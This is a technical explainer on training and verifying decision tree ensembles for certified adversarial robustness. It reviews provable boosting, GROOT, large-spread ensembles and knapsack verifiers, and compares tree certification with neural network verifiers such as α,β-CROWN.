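The average radius rose on all five datasets, but by very different amounts. On cod-rna, it rose by 0.02 and the model lost 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. The ε used in training does not reliably predict the radius achieved. Training at ε = 0.2 gave an average r* of 0.054 on cod-rna, while training at ε = 0.3 gave 0.406 on breast cancer. These averages cover only inputs that the model classifies correctly. Three of the robust models also have deeper trees than their ordinary counterparts.

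### Training on a certified bound

Andriushchenko and Hein instead minimise an upper bound on the robust loss, which is the highest loss an attacker can cause within ε. The loss L falls as the margin yF(x) rises, so the attacker's best choice is the change that gives the lowest margin. If the ensemble F consists of trees f_1 to f_T and f is the next tree, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(yF(x+\delta)+yf(x+\delta)\big) \;\le\; L\Big(\tilde G + \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} yf(x+\delta)\Big), \qquad \tilde G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} yf_t(x+\delta)$$

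The right-hand side is an upper bound because it lets the attacker choose a different change for each tree. This is the crude check from the first section, now used for training. It needs only one stored number per example, G̃, which the algorithm updates after each new tree. With the exponential loss, the bound factors into a weight and a term for the new tree, as in ordinary boosting:

$$e^{-\tilde G} \cdot e^{-\min yf(x+\delta)}$$

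The weight is now largest for examples that an attacker could push furthest into the wrong class.

The new tree grows one split at a time. A split on feature j at threshold b outputs w_l on the left and w_l + w_r on the right. Training has to solve

$$\min_{w_l,\,w_r} \sum_i L\big(\tilde G_i + y_i w_l + m_i\big), \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if example } i \text{ can only go left} \\ y_i w_r & \text{if it can only go right} \\ \min(0,\, y_i w_r) & \text{if it can go either way} \end{cases}$$

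This problem is convex. Each m_i is either linear in w_r or the minimum of two linear functions, so it is concave, and a convex decreasing loss applied to a concave function is convex. Any local minimum of the total loss over all examples is therefore a global minimum. The algorithm alternates between updating w_l and w_r until they converge.

For the ten examples above, the total exponential loss before the first tree is 10. With the split on x1, every example can go either way and ends up on whichever side is worse for it. The best the tree can do is output zero on both sides, and the loss stays at 10. With the split on x2, the left leaf contains only negative examples, so its ideal output would be minus infinity. Andriushchenko and Hein cap leaf outputs at -1 and +1, so this leaf gets -1. The right leaf, with five positive examples and one negative, gets ½ ln 5, or about 0.80. The loss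 falls to

$$4e^{-1} + 5e^{-0.80} + e^{0.80} \approx 5.9$$

Without an attacker, the split on x1 would bring the loss down to 3.7, so ordinary boosting with the same cap would choose it.

The method also chooses thresholds differently, trying positions just over ε from each training value, where the set of ambiguous examples changes. If a range of thresholds gives the same loss, it takes the middle. On x2, every threshold between 0.35 and 0.65 gives the same loss, so it picks 0.5.

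### Why the trees need pruning

A split that lowers the loss in its own branch can raise the loss of the whole tree. A split usually helps some examples and hurts others. If an attacker can still send the helped examples to a bad leaf in another branch, the split only adds to the tree's loss.

Once a tree is complete, the algorithm therefore works upwards from the leaves and removes splits that don't lower the bound for the whole tree. At most, it removes every split except the one at the root, which is sure to lower the bound, so every new tree reduces the bound on the training loss. This also holds when the algorithm scales down each new tree by a constant factor, a common way to prevent overfitting, because the bound is convex in the leaf outputs.

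In the worst case, training time grows with the square of the number of examples, compared with n log n for XGBoost.

### Results on eight two-class datasets

Andriushchenko and Hein compared boosted trees of depth 4. The table shows the plain test error, the exact robust test error from the integer program, and the upper bound from the crude check, all in percent:

| Dataset | ε | Plain: ordinary | Plain: provable | Exact: ordinary | Exact: worst-case splits | Exact: provable | Bound: ordinary | Bound: provable |
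|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 81.0 | 13.1 | 6.6 | 81.8 | 6.6 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7 | 27.3 | 55.2 | 40.3 | 35.7 | 61.7 | 35.7 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 41.6 | 24.2 | 21.3 | 47.1 | 21.4 |
| Digits, 1 against 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 90.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 96.0 | 1.4 |
| Digits, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 89.6 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 100 | 4.1 |
| Images of shoes | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 99.8 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 99.9 | 8.1 |
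| Traffic signs, 100 against roadworks | 0.03 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Traffic signs, 30 against 70 | 0.03 | 14.2 | 13.8 | 31.4 | 28.8 | 20.9 | 32.6 | 21.4 |

(For the ordinary cod-rna model, the paper's main table prints 37.6% as the exact error. The appendix lists 37.6% as the lower bound from an attack and 41.6% as the exact value.)

Provable boosting had the lowest robust error on all eight datasets. Some of the differences come from only a few cases. For example, the breast cancer test set has 137 patients, so the gap between 13.1% and 6.6% is nine people. Worst-case splitting helped on seven datasets, but on one pair of traffic signs it gave a less robust model than ordinary training.

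The plain error rose on six datasets, stayed the same on breast cancer, and fell slightly on one pair of traffic signs. The largest increase was on diabetes, from 22.7% to 27.3%. When the researchers varied the radius ε on three datasets, a larger ε generally lowered accuracy, although a moderate ε improved it slightly on the shoe images. For diabetes and cod-rna, they chose smaller radii than Chen and colleagues had used, so that robust models could stay about as accurate as ordinary ones.

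For decision stumps, the same approach can minimise the exact robust loss, because the attacker's problem can be solved separately for each feature. Training on the bound instead gave similar robust errors in about a quarter of the time. Trees of depth 4 were more robust than stumps on every dataset except diabetes.

### Why the cheap bound becomes nearly exact

After provable training, the crude check overestimated the robust error by at most half a percentage point on these datasets, compared with up to 10 points for ordinary models. On the digits 2 and 6, the check certified no images for the ordinary model, although the model was robust on about a tenth of them.

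The crude check is too pessimistic only when the worst leaves of different trees require conflicting changes, as tree A's +1 and tree B's +2 do in the running example at ε = 0.2. The check's score of +2.5 bounds the exponential loss at e^2.5, or about 12, while the true robust loss is e^-0.5, or about 0.6. If tree B's threshold moves from 0.4 to 0.25, no allowed change reaches its +2 leaf, and the check gives the exact worst-case score of -0.5.

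Training on the bound penalises such conflicts even when no real attack can exploit them, so it tends to remove them. In the digit models, for example, almost all thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7 after provable training. With a radius of 0.3, an attacker can raise a pixel from 0 only to 0.3, or lower one from 1 only to 0.7. Since more than 80% of pixels are 0 or 1, most splits have only one reachable side, which leaves few conflicts between trees.

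The bound is looser with more classes. On all ten digits, the exact robust error was 12.5% and the bound was 15.8%. On ten kinds of clothing, they were 23.2% and 25.9%. This may be partly because training handles each class separately and lets the attacker use a different change against each. The trees in these models are also much deeper, with up to 30 levels. Computing the bound for all 10,000 digit images took 4.6 seconds, while computing the exact error took 5.5 days.

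### Training for l1 and l2 distance

For l1 and l2 distance, Wang and colleagues build the attacker's shared budget into training by tracking how much of it each example has used on the way to a node. For lp distance, the remaining budget is

$$\epsilon(x) = \Big(\epsilon^p - \sum_{t \in E} |x_{j_t} - b_t|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where E contains the splits that the attacker had to cross to reach the node, and split t tests feature j_t at threshold b_t. In tree C of the running example, reaching the lower split from (0.5, 0.5) means raising x2 by 0.15. With an l1 budget of 0.2, only 0.05 is left, so x1 can't fall to 0.4. With an l-infinity radius of 0.2, it could.

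The researchers also found it important to start training with a small budget and increase it gradually. These are the results for ensembles of five trees of depth 5, with the plain error followed by the robust error under l1 changes:

| Dataset | l1 radius | Ordinary training | l-infinity training | l1 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.0 | 0.7% / 99.3% | 0.7% / 99.6% | 9.6% / 47.1% |
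| Digits, 1 against 5 | 0.8 | 0.6% / 97.4% | 0.6% / 64.1% | 4.6% / 36.2% |
| Digits, 2 against 6 | 0.6 | 4.1% / 100% | 2.0% / 52.3% | 7.6% / 39.7% |
| Images of shoes | 0.5 | 4.7% / 99.9% | 7.9% / 89.5% | 18.7% / 65.2% |

Training for l1 distance gave the lowest robust errors, but they were still high, and the plain error rose sharply. For the image datasets, the researchers trained on a sample of 5,000 images to save time, which may account for part of that rise. Sampling can't explain the result on breast cancer, where they used the full training set.

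Training for l-infinity distance protects against l1 changes nearly as well as l1 training when both radii are equal, because every change within an l1 radius of 0.3 is also within an l-infinity radius of 0.3. For 20 stumps on the digits 2 and 6, the robust l1 error at 0.3 was 9.6% after l-infinity training and 8.2% after l1 training. L1 training has a larger advantage at larger l1 radii.

### Faster splits and optimal trees

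Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replaced the four-case approximation with a formula. Their algorithm, GROOT, uses the fact that a split carries no information when both sides have the same mix of classes. Suppose only malicious examples can move. Let L₀ and R₀ be the numbers of benign examples on the left and right, L₁ and R₁ the numbers of malicious examples that can't change sides, and I the number that can. The attacker wants to place x of the movable examples on the left so that

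$$\frac{L_1+x}{L_0} = \frac{R_1+I-x}{R_0}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = \frac{L_0(R_1+I)-L_1R_0}{L_0+R_0}$$

For example, a split might have 6 benign and 1 malicious example on the left, 4 benign and 3 malicious on the right, and 6 more malicious examples just to the right of the threshold. The formula gives x = 5. Moving five of those six to the left leaves 6 of each class on the left and 4 of each on the right, which raises the Gini score from 0.36 to 0.5. The worst of the four cases in the earlier method, moving all six, gives 0.495, almost as bad. If x is not a whole number or is out of range, GROOT adjusts it to the nearest possible value.

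A user of GROOT can set a separate perturbation limit for each feature and let only one class attack. The one-class option suits spam filtering, because only spammers want their messages misclassified. Another setting specifies the share of malicious users expected to attack.

On 14 datasets, with single trees of depth 4 and changes of up to 0.1, the average accuracy under attack was 56% for ordinary trees, 75% for the four-case method, and 77% for GROOT. TREANT, a more flexible method that uses a numerical solver for every split, also reached 77% but took about 100 times as long as GROOT.

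All these methods are greedy, meaning that they choose the best split at each node without accounting for later splits. This can fail even when a robust tree exists. Suppose the examples form four tight, equally large clusters at the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners have the same class. No single split down the middle improves the Gini score, so a greedy method has no basis for making one. Yet a tree with two levels of splits separates the classes perfectly and with a wide margin. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) optimizes the whole tree at once and uses GROOT and TREANT as its greedy baselines. Finding an optimal tree is NP-complete even without an attacker, so this approach is practical only for problems of moderate size.

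### How the methods compare

The 2025 study *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compared eight training methods on six datasets, using at most 10,000 examples from each. It tuned the settings of every method, including the ordinary ones, for both plain accuracy and accuracy under attack. The table shows the median accuracy under attack, in percent, for six of the methods:

| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Ordinary boosting | GROOT forest | Four-case forest | Four-case boosting | Provable boosting (stumps) |
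|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 86 | 84 | 86 | 88 | 87 | 83 |
| Malware | 41 | 45 | 58 | 57 | 46 | 60 |
| Ionosphere | 83 | 80 | 92 | 88 | 80 | 90 |
| German credit | 70 | 66 | 69 | 71 | 70 | 72 |
| Card fraud | 10 | 3 | 76 | 73 | 41 | 78 |
| Adult income | 84 | 81 | 84 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Provable boosting was best or tied for best on four datasets, but it took between 11 seconds and 47 minutes to train. The GROOT and four-case forests did nearly as well and trained in about 4 seconds or less. TREANT did not finish on the three larger datasets within 48 hours. On wine, German credit and adult income, ordinary forests with well-chosen settings did about as well as the robust methods.

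The large differences on card fraud call for some caution. Although the study set the radius so that only about 10% of attacks on an ordinary forest would succeed, the ordinary forest in the table fell from 77% accuracy to 10%. Either the two forests differed greatly or one of the figures is wrong. Provable boosting had 78% accuracy on this dataset both with and without attacks. A model that nearly always predicts the more common class would show the same pattern, and the researchers warn that such models can look robust.

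The study's medians show that four-case boosting improved robustness over ordinary boosting on five of the six datasets, though the improvement on malware was tiny. The study nevertheless concludes that four-case boosting did not improve robustness.

Models that were fast to train were not always fast to verify. Verifying the GROOT and four-case forests with the integer program took 10 to 100 times as long as training them, whereas verifying the models from provable boosting took about a tenth of their training time. Both times matter when tuning a model for robustness, because each candidate has to be trained and verified.

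## Can an ensemble be built so that exact verification is cheap?

An ensemble can be built for fast exact verification when the radius is small. Provable boosting makes the crude check nearly exact as a side effect, whereas *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) imposes a condition on the thresholds that guarantees fast exact verification for every input. Its verifier took about two minutes to check a 101-tree forest on a full test set of the handwritten digits 2 and 6. Silva, the box-splitting verifier, took four hours on an ordinary forest of the same size and left 190 images undecided. However, the developer has to fix the radius before training, and the condition becomes very restrictive as the radius grows.

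### Keeping the thresholds of different trees apart

Exact verification is hard because attacks on different trees can conflict, as those on trees A and B do in the running example. Calzavara and colleagues rule out such conflicts by limiting how close the thresholds of different trees can be. The spread of an ensemble is the smallest gap between two thresholds on the same feature in different trees:

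$$\psi = \min \{\, |v - v'| : v \text{ and } v' \text{ are thresholds on the same feature in two different trees} \,\}$$

An ensemble is large-spread for radius k if ψ > 2k. Thresholds within one tree can be as close together as they like.

The factor of 2 ensures that, for any given input, each feature can affect at most one tree. Suppose that moving a feature by at most k could cross a threshold v in one tree, and that moving it by at most k, perhaps in the other direction, could cross v' in another tree. Both thresholds would lie within k of the feature's original value, so they would be at most 2k apart, which the condition forbids. The smallest attack on a tree changes only features that affect that tree, so these attacks change different features for different trees, and an attacker can combine them without one undoing another.

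The formal definition measures the gap with the same norm that limits the attacker. This makes no difference for l1, l2 or l-infinity, but in l0 any two different numbers are at distance 1. If the attacker can change even one feature, the spread must exceed 2, so an ensemble is large-spread for l0 only if no two trees share a feature.

The running example fails the large-spread condition at every radius, because trees B and C both split x1 at 0.4 and the spread is 0. Moving B's threshold to 0.1 and C's lower threshold to 0.35 fixes this. Tree A still splits x1 at 0.6 and 0.9, so the smallest gap between thresholds in different trees is 0.25 and the ensemble is large-spread for every radius below 0.125. Only inputs with x1 above 0.9 and x2 above 0.65 score above zero, as before, so r* for the input (0.5, 0.5) is still 0.4.

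### Majority voting: sort the flips and add them up

The 2023 method applies to forests in which each tree casts one vote. With an odd number m of trees, an attacker needs (m + 1)/2 wrong votes. The verifier first finds the smallest change that makes each tree vote for the wrong class, using a single-tree traversal like the one in the second section. A tree that already votes for the wrong class needs no change, and the verifier ignores any tree that needs a change larger than k. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees remain, the input is robust.

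Otherwise, the verifier sorts the changes by size and combines the (m + 1)/2 smallest, which are the attacker's best choice because every vote counts equally. Since the changes affect different features, their combined size is the sum of their sizes in l0 and l1, the square root of the sum of their squared sizes in l2, and the largest size in l-infinity. An attack exists exactly when the combined size is at most k.

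For example, suppose a forest has five trees. Changing one feature, different for each tree, by 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08 flips the first four, and nothing flips the fifth. The attacker needs three flips for a majority, and the three smallest changes have a combined size of 0.05 in l-infinity, 0.062 in l2 and 0.10 in l1. At k = 0.06, the attacker therefore succeeds only in l-infinity.

For a forest with N nodes in total, this takes O(N + m log m) time, whichever of the distances the attacker uses.

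### Boosted trees: exact again for l-infinity

Some trees in a boosted ensemble affect the score more than others, so an attacker may have to choose between a small change that barely moves the score and a larger one that moves it a lot. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) therefore assigns each reachable leaf a gain, which is how far the leaf moves the score towards the wrong class compared with the leaf the input reaches now. The attacker picks at most one new leaf per tree and tries to maximise the total gain within the radius.

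In a large-spread ensemble under l-infinity distance, the attacker can take the best reachable leaf in every tree at once, so the crude check from the first section is exact. The verifier adds up the attacker's gains from these leaves in time proportional to the number of nodes.

The input (0.83, 0.6) in the altered example scores -2.5. Raising x1 by just over 0.07 moves tree A to its +3 leaf, and raising x2 by just over 0.05 moves tree C to its -0.5 leaf. Each change adds 2 to the score. Within an l-infinity radius of 0.1, the attacker can make both changes and reach +1.5. Within an l1 radius of 0.1, the attacker can make only one, because the two changes add up to more than 0.12. The highest score the attacker can reach is then -0.5, so the input is robust.

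### A knapsack for the other distances

With a shared budget, choosing the leaves is a knapsack problem. Let w_ij be the cost of reaching leaf j of tree i, let g_ij be its gain, and let M(i, q) be the highest total gain from the first i trees with a budget of q. Then M(0, q) = 0 and

$$M(i, q) = \max\Big\{ M(i-1, q),\; \max_{j:\, w_{ij} \le q} \big( M(i-1, q - w_{ij}) + g_{ij} \big) \Big\}$$

The first option keeps the input in its current leaf of tree i, and the second moves it to another leaf. The input is robust if the last entry, which covers all trees and the full budget, is too small to change the class.

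The table needs whole numbers. In l0, it uses the number of changed features. In l1, the verifier multiplies the distances by a power of ten, and in l2 it multiplies their squares. It can also round these values down and the budget up, which keeps the certificates sound but may leave some robust inputs uncertified. The running time is proportional to the number of leaves times the number of budget steps. Each extra decimal place multiplies the steps by ten, so the method is pseudo-polynomial rather than polynomial.

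Calzavara and colleagues prove that l1 verification remains NP-hard by reducing subset sum to it. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of positive integers add up to a target G. Each number s becomes a stump on its own feature, and the stump outputs s if the feature is above s and 0 otherwise. Every feature starts at 1/(m + 1), where m is the length of the list. The attacker has an l1 budget of G and needs a score of at least G.

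Crossing a stump's threshold uses just over s - 1/(m + 1) of the attacker's perturbation budget and adds s to the score. The 1/(m + 1) terms add up to less than 1, so the attacker can only cross stumps whose numbers sum to less than G + 1. The sum must also be at least G, so an attack exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to G. No two trees share a feature, so the ensemble is large-spread at any radius.

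The paper claims the same result for l0 and for every whole-number p above 1, but those parts of the proof have errors. For p above 1, the construction raises the numbers to the power p where it should take roots. For example, when p = 2, the numbers are 3 and 4, and the target is 5, the construction produces an ensemble that an attacker can flip, even though no subset adds up to 5. The conclusion is still correct, because Wang and colleagues' earlier proof for stumps also puts each stump on its own feature.

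The NP-hardness claim can't be right for l0 unless P = NP. An attacker gains nothing by changing more features than the trees test, so the knapsack method never needs more budget steps than the size of the ensemble, and it runs in polynomial time. The printed proof turns each number s into a tree with s splits. The tree's size is therefore exponential in the number of digits in s, so the reduction isn't polynomial.

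### Training a large-spread ensemble

Standard random forests are far from meeting the large-spread condition. In the 2023 experiments, every pair of trees violated it because the trees reused the same important features and thresholds. Finding a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard, even when one exists.

The training tool therefore also moves thresholds. It trains two to six times as many trees as it needs, starts the forest with a random one, and repeatedly adds the tree with the fewest conflicting features. Whenever two thresholds are too close, it lowers the lower one and raises the higher one by a random amount. If conflicts remain after 100 or 500 rounds of this, depending on the setting, it discards the new tree. For larger forests, it can also divide the features into groups, train a smaller forest on each group and merge them.

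Training 101 trees of depth 6 took at most 35 seconds at the smallest radius tested on each dataset. At the largest radius, it took 137 seconds for the digits and about half an hour for web spam.

The boosted version, an extension of LightGBM, is simpler. Once a tree has used a threshold, later trees can't use any threshold on that feature within 2k of it. Training can therefore fit later trees to the thresholds that remain, whereas the forest method moves thresholds after training. Training may stop early if no useful thresholds are left.

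### Accuracy and robustness

Both papers use two-class problems. The table shows results at the largest l-infinity radius tested on each dataset, in percent. The forests have 101 trees of depth 6. Ranges appear where Silva left some inputs of the ordinary model undecided:

| Model and dataset | Radius | Test error: ordinary | Test error: large-spread | Robust test error: ordinary | Robust test error: large-spread |
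|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, T-shirts against dresses | 0.015 | 4 | 8 | 48 to 50 | 11 |
| Forest, digits 2 against 6 | 0.015 | 1 | 1 | 28 to 38 | 6 |
| Forest, malware | 0.015 | 2 | 12 | 22 | 12 |
| Forest, web spam | 0.0006 | 6 | 15 | 19 | 18 |
| Boosted, T-shirts against dresses | 0.015 | 3 | 3 | 11 to 53 | 12 |
| Boosted, digits 2 against 6 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 5 to 25 | 3 |
| Boosted, web spam | 0.0008 | 1 | 1 | 3 to 39 | 4 |

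The forests lost a lot of accuracy on malware and web spam. Calzavara and colleagues found that the ordinary web spam model relied partly on features whose values are mostly near zero. Useful thresholds on such features lie close together, so few trees can use them. Boosting avoided this loss under l-infinity and reduced accuracy by at most three percentage points under l0 and l1.

Robustness usually improved, although the method doesn't train for it. For the boosted models, how much it improved is often unclear, because the ordinary model's robust error is known only within a wide range. Robustness sometimes got worse. On clothing images with an l1 radius of 0.15, for example, the robust error rose from 28% to 34%. The researchers attribute this to the large-spread model being smaller.

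### Time and memory

For the digit forest, the large-spread verifier took 129 seconds and 0.03 GB of memory. Silva, with limits of 60 seconds and 64 GB per image, took 14,448 seconds and reached its memory limit. With the time limit raised to 10 minutes, Silva still left 166 images undecided.

The gains for boosted models vary more. These are the times for 500 test inputs, with ranges covering the three radii tested for each distance:

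| Dataset | l-infinity: Silva | l-infinity: large-spread | l1: integer program | l1: large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts against dresses | 172 to 3,448 s | 3 to 12 s | 37 to 74 s | 4 to 8 s |
| Digits 2 against 6 | 1 to 4 s | 3 to 13 s | 42 to 157 s | 3 to 8 s |
| Web spam | 216 to 2,142 s | 4 to 5 s | 179 to 424 s | 4 to 5 s |

Silva was as fast or faster on the digits, and the researchers have no clear explanation.

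Both papers ran the general verifiers on ordinary models and the new verifier on large-spread ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model on speed from that of the verifier. On a large-spread boosted model, Veritas's guided search would start from the crude bound, which is already exact for l-infinity, so it should certify robust inputs immediately.

The paper on boosted trees also checks rules for models that detect spam on Twitter. One rule says that changing one chosen feature, such as the number of daily tweets, to any value must not move the score by more than 8. If only one tree tests that feature, the verifier only has to check that tree's outputs. The models satisfied all three rules on every test input, and checking one rule on 63,401 web links took at most 12 seconds. But a model can satisfy this rule and still be easy to fool, because a limit of 8 is loose.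 LightGBM converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, so a shift from -4 to +4 raises the probability of spam from 2% to 98%.

### What the condition costs

The guarantee holds only for radii below half the spread. In the altered example, that limit is 0.125, although r* for (0.5, 0.5) is 0.4. A developer who later needs a larger radius generally has to retrain the model.

When used beyond its radius, the verifier still gives a sound bound for l-infinity, but the bound may no longer be exact. For l1 and l2, it can produce false certificates. For example, if two trees share a threshold and a change of 0.1 flips both, the verifier would count that change twice. It could then certify a radius of 0.15, even though an attack exists at 0.1.

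Large radii leave very few thresholds to choose from. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, the trees that test it need thresholds more than 2k apart for radius k, so fewer than 1/(2k) + 1 trees can test it. That allows up to 34 trees per feature at a radius of 0.015, but only two at 0.3. Provable boosting still worked well on the digits 2 and 6 at 0.3, which is ten times the largest l-infinity radius in the large-spread experiments. It is therefore the more practical choice for radii that large.

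More classes would tighten the restriction further, because comparing two classes of a boosted model involves the trees of both, and the thresholds would have to be far apart across both sets. No later work appears to have extended the large-spread condition to more classes or larger radii. Cazzaro's *Publications* lists 2025 papers on decision trees, but they are about poisoning and watermarking.

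## Are tree ensembles easier to certify than neural networks?

Tree ensembles are easier to certify in some respects. Certification is equally hard for both in the worst case, but simple bounds are often nearly exact for a tree ensemble, whereas a network usually needs special training before a verifier can prove much about its robustness. With that training, networks now have the best certified results on the standard image benchmarks. There is little direct evidence either way for tabular data, where trees are most useful.

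### The worst case is hard for both

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. As Chen and colleagues note, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so tree ensembles have no advantage in complexity class.

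As with trees, writing a 3-SAT formula as a neural network shows that certification is hard. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, uses such networks to catch faulty tools, because the organisers know the right answers in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes these networks, which have a single hidden layer of m + 2n neurons for a formula with m clauses and n variables.

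That many neurons are enough because each clause needs one and each variable needs two. The clause "u or v or w" becomes the neuron max(0, 1 - u - v - w), with 1 - u in place of u if the variable is negated. When all inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. But inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and if every input is 0.5, every clause neuron outputs 0 and any formula seems to have a solution. To rule out such inputs, two neurons per variable compute max(0, x) - max(0, 2x - 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, and the verifier accepts only inputs for which these terms are all zero. Trees don't need this step because a split at 0.5 already turns every number into true or false.

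Having few features also makes neural networks easier to certify. With two inputs, each of the N neurons in a single hidden layer switches on or off across a line. N lines cut the plane into at most 1 + N + N(N - 1)/2 regions, and the score is linear on each region, so a verifier can check them one by one.

### A two-neuron example

For a tree ensemble, the crude check bounds each tree exactly, so error can enter only when it adds the bounds together, because the sum may combine leaves that no single input can reach together. In a neural network, the same kind of error can occur at every layer and build up from one layer to the next.

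Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5$$

At (0.5, 0.5) both neurons output 0, so the score is -0.5 and the class is negative. At ε = 0.2, each input lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which computes a lowest and highest value for each neuron and passes these on to the next layer. Here both weighted sums range from -0.4 to 0.4, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 0.4, and the score is at most 0.4 + 0.4 - 0.5 = +0.3. But h₁ reaches 0.4 only if x2 rises to 0.7, and h₂ only if x2 falls to 0.3, so they can't both reach 0.4 at once. Trees A and B have the same kind of conflict.

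Linear bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Over the range from -0.4 to 0.4, the function max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 0.4)/2. Replacing both neurons with their lines gives

$$\text{score} \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2 - 0.6}{2} + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 0.4}{2} - 0.5 \;=\; x_1 - 0.6 \;\le\; 0.1$$

The x2 terms cancel, which removes part of the conflict, but the bound is still positive.

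The verifier removes the remaining slack in the bound by branching, which means splitting the problem according to whether a neuron is on (its sum is positive) or off. If h₁ is off, the score is at most 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1. If h₁ is on, the bound is still +0.1, so the verifier also splits on h₂. With both on, the score is 2x1 - 1.5, which is at most -0.1. With only h₁ on, it is x1 + x2 - 1.5, also at most -0.1. The score is negative in every case, so the input is robust at 0.2.

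| Method | Score bound at ε = 0.2 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | +0.3 | 0.125 |
| Linear bounds | +0.1 | 0.167 |
| Linear bounds with branching on both neurons | -0.1 | 0.25 |

So far this looks much like merging trees, but the two differ if the score feeds another layer. A neuron that computes max(0, score) outputs 0 for every input within 0.2, but interval propagation gives an upper bound of 0.3 on its output. If the next layer multiplies that output by 10, the error in the bound grows from 0.3 to 3.

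The branches are also harder to work with than boxes. The neuron h₁ is on when x1 + x2 > 1, which cuts the square of allowed inputs along a diagonal. The graph method for trees doesn't work for such slanted regions, and checking whether a set of conditions can all hold at once requires solving a linear program instead of comparing interval endpoints. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP in 2026, builds these conditions into its linear bounds and processes many branches at once on a GPU. For networks with few inputs, some tools split the input box instead, as VoTE and Silva do for trees.

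### Models trained only against attacks

The best evidence that tree ensembles are easier to certify comes from models trained with attacks but without proved bounds. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network this way on handwritten digits. At an l-infinity radius of 0.3, it withstood a strong set of attacks on 93.8% of test images, but α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within a 1,000-second limit. The same happened with their attack-trained networks for photographs, even at much smaller radii.

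For the boosted trees that Andriushchenko and Hein trained on attacks, the crude check overestimated the exact robust test error by at most 0.8 percentage points on each of eight two-class datasets.

The two experiments weren't matched, because the trees had a depth of only 4 and two classes to separate, while the networks had ten or more classes. The fast methods can also fail on large tree ensembles, as they did on the HIGGS model. Still, the difference between an error of under one point for the trees and no certificates for the networks is very large.

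Certified training closes most of this gap for networks. Melis and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the attack-trained one on altered images, while also minimising a loss computed from interval bounds. On digits, attacks failed on 94.6% of images and the verifier certified 94.0%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures were 36.7% and 35.8% at radius 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. The training also lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.6% to 53.7%.

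Surprisingly, training on loose interval bounds works better than training on tighter linear ones. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier work that the tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

### The 2019 comparison on images

Andriushchenko and Hein compared their provably trained trees with published results for convolutional networks, which are designed for images. The table shows their trees and the network with the best proved bound on each dataset, in percent. The ranges for networks run from the attack's lower bound to the proved upper bound:

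| Dataset | Radius | Trees: test error | Trees: robust error | Network: test error | Network: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 2.68 | 12.46 | 1.66 | 6.12 to 8.05 |
| Clothing | 0.1 | 14.15 | 23.17 | 14.50 | 26.60 to 30.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 58.46 | 74.69 | 50.51 | 65.23 to 67.96 |

The trees won on clothing and lost on the other two. They also beat several other networks, but some of those wins may come from weak verification of the networks. One digit network had a proved bound of 19.32%, well above the trees' 12.46%. But attacks succeeded on only 7.95% of images, so that network could be more robust than the trees.

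The trees' figures are exact values from the integer program. With the crude check's looser bounds, the trees would still have won on clothing.

Andriushchenko and Hein thought the close results reflected poorly on the networks. They argued that certified training had restricted the networks so heavily that they did little better than tree ensembles, which decide by comparing individual pixels with thresholds.

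### What has changed since

Networks have since taken the lead on all three datasets. These are proved upper bounds on the robust test error, in percent:

| Dataset | Radius | Trees, 2019 | Best network in the 2019 comparison | Later network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 12.46 | 8.05 | 6.02 |
| Clothing | 0.1 | 23.17 | 30.70 | 20.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 74.69 | 67.96 | 59.61 |

The digit result comes from Melis and colleagues, and the clothing result comes from *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021). The CIFAR-10 result comes from SortNet, a specialised architecture. The best ReLU network that Melis and colleagues list has a bound of 64.16%, less than four points better than the 2019 figure.

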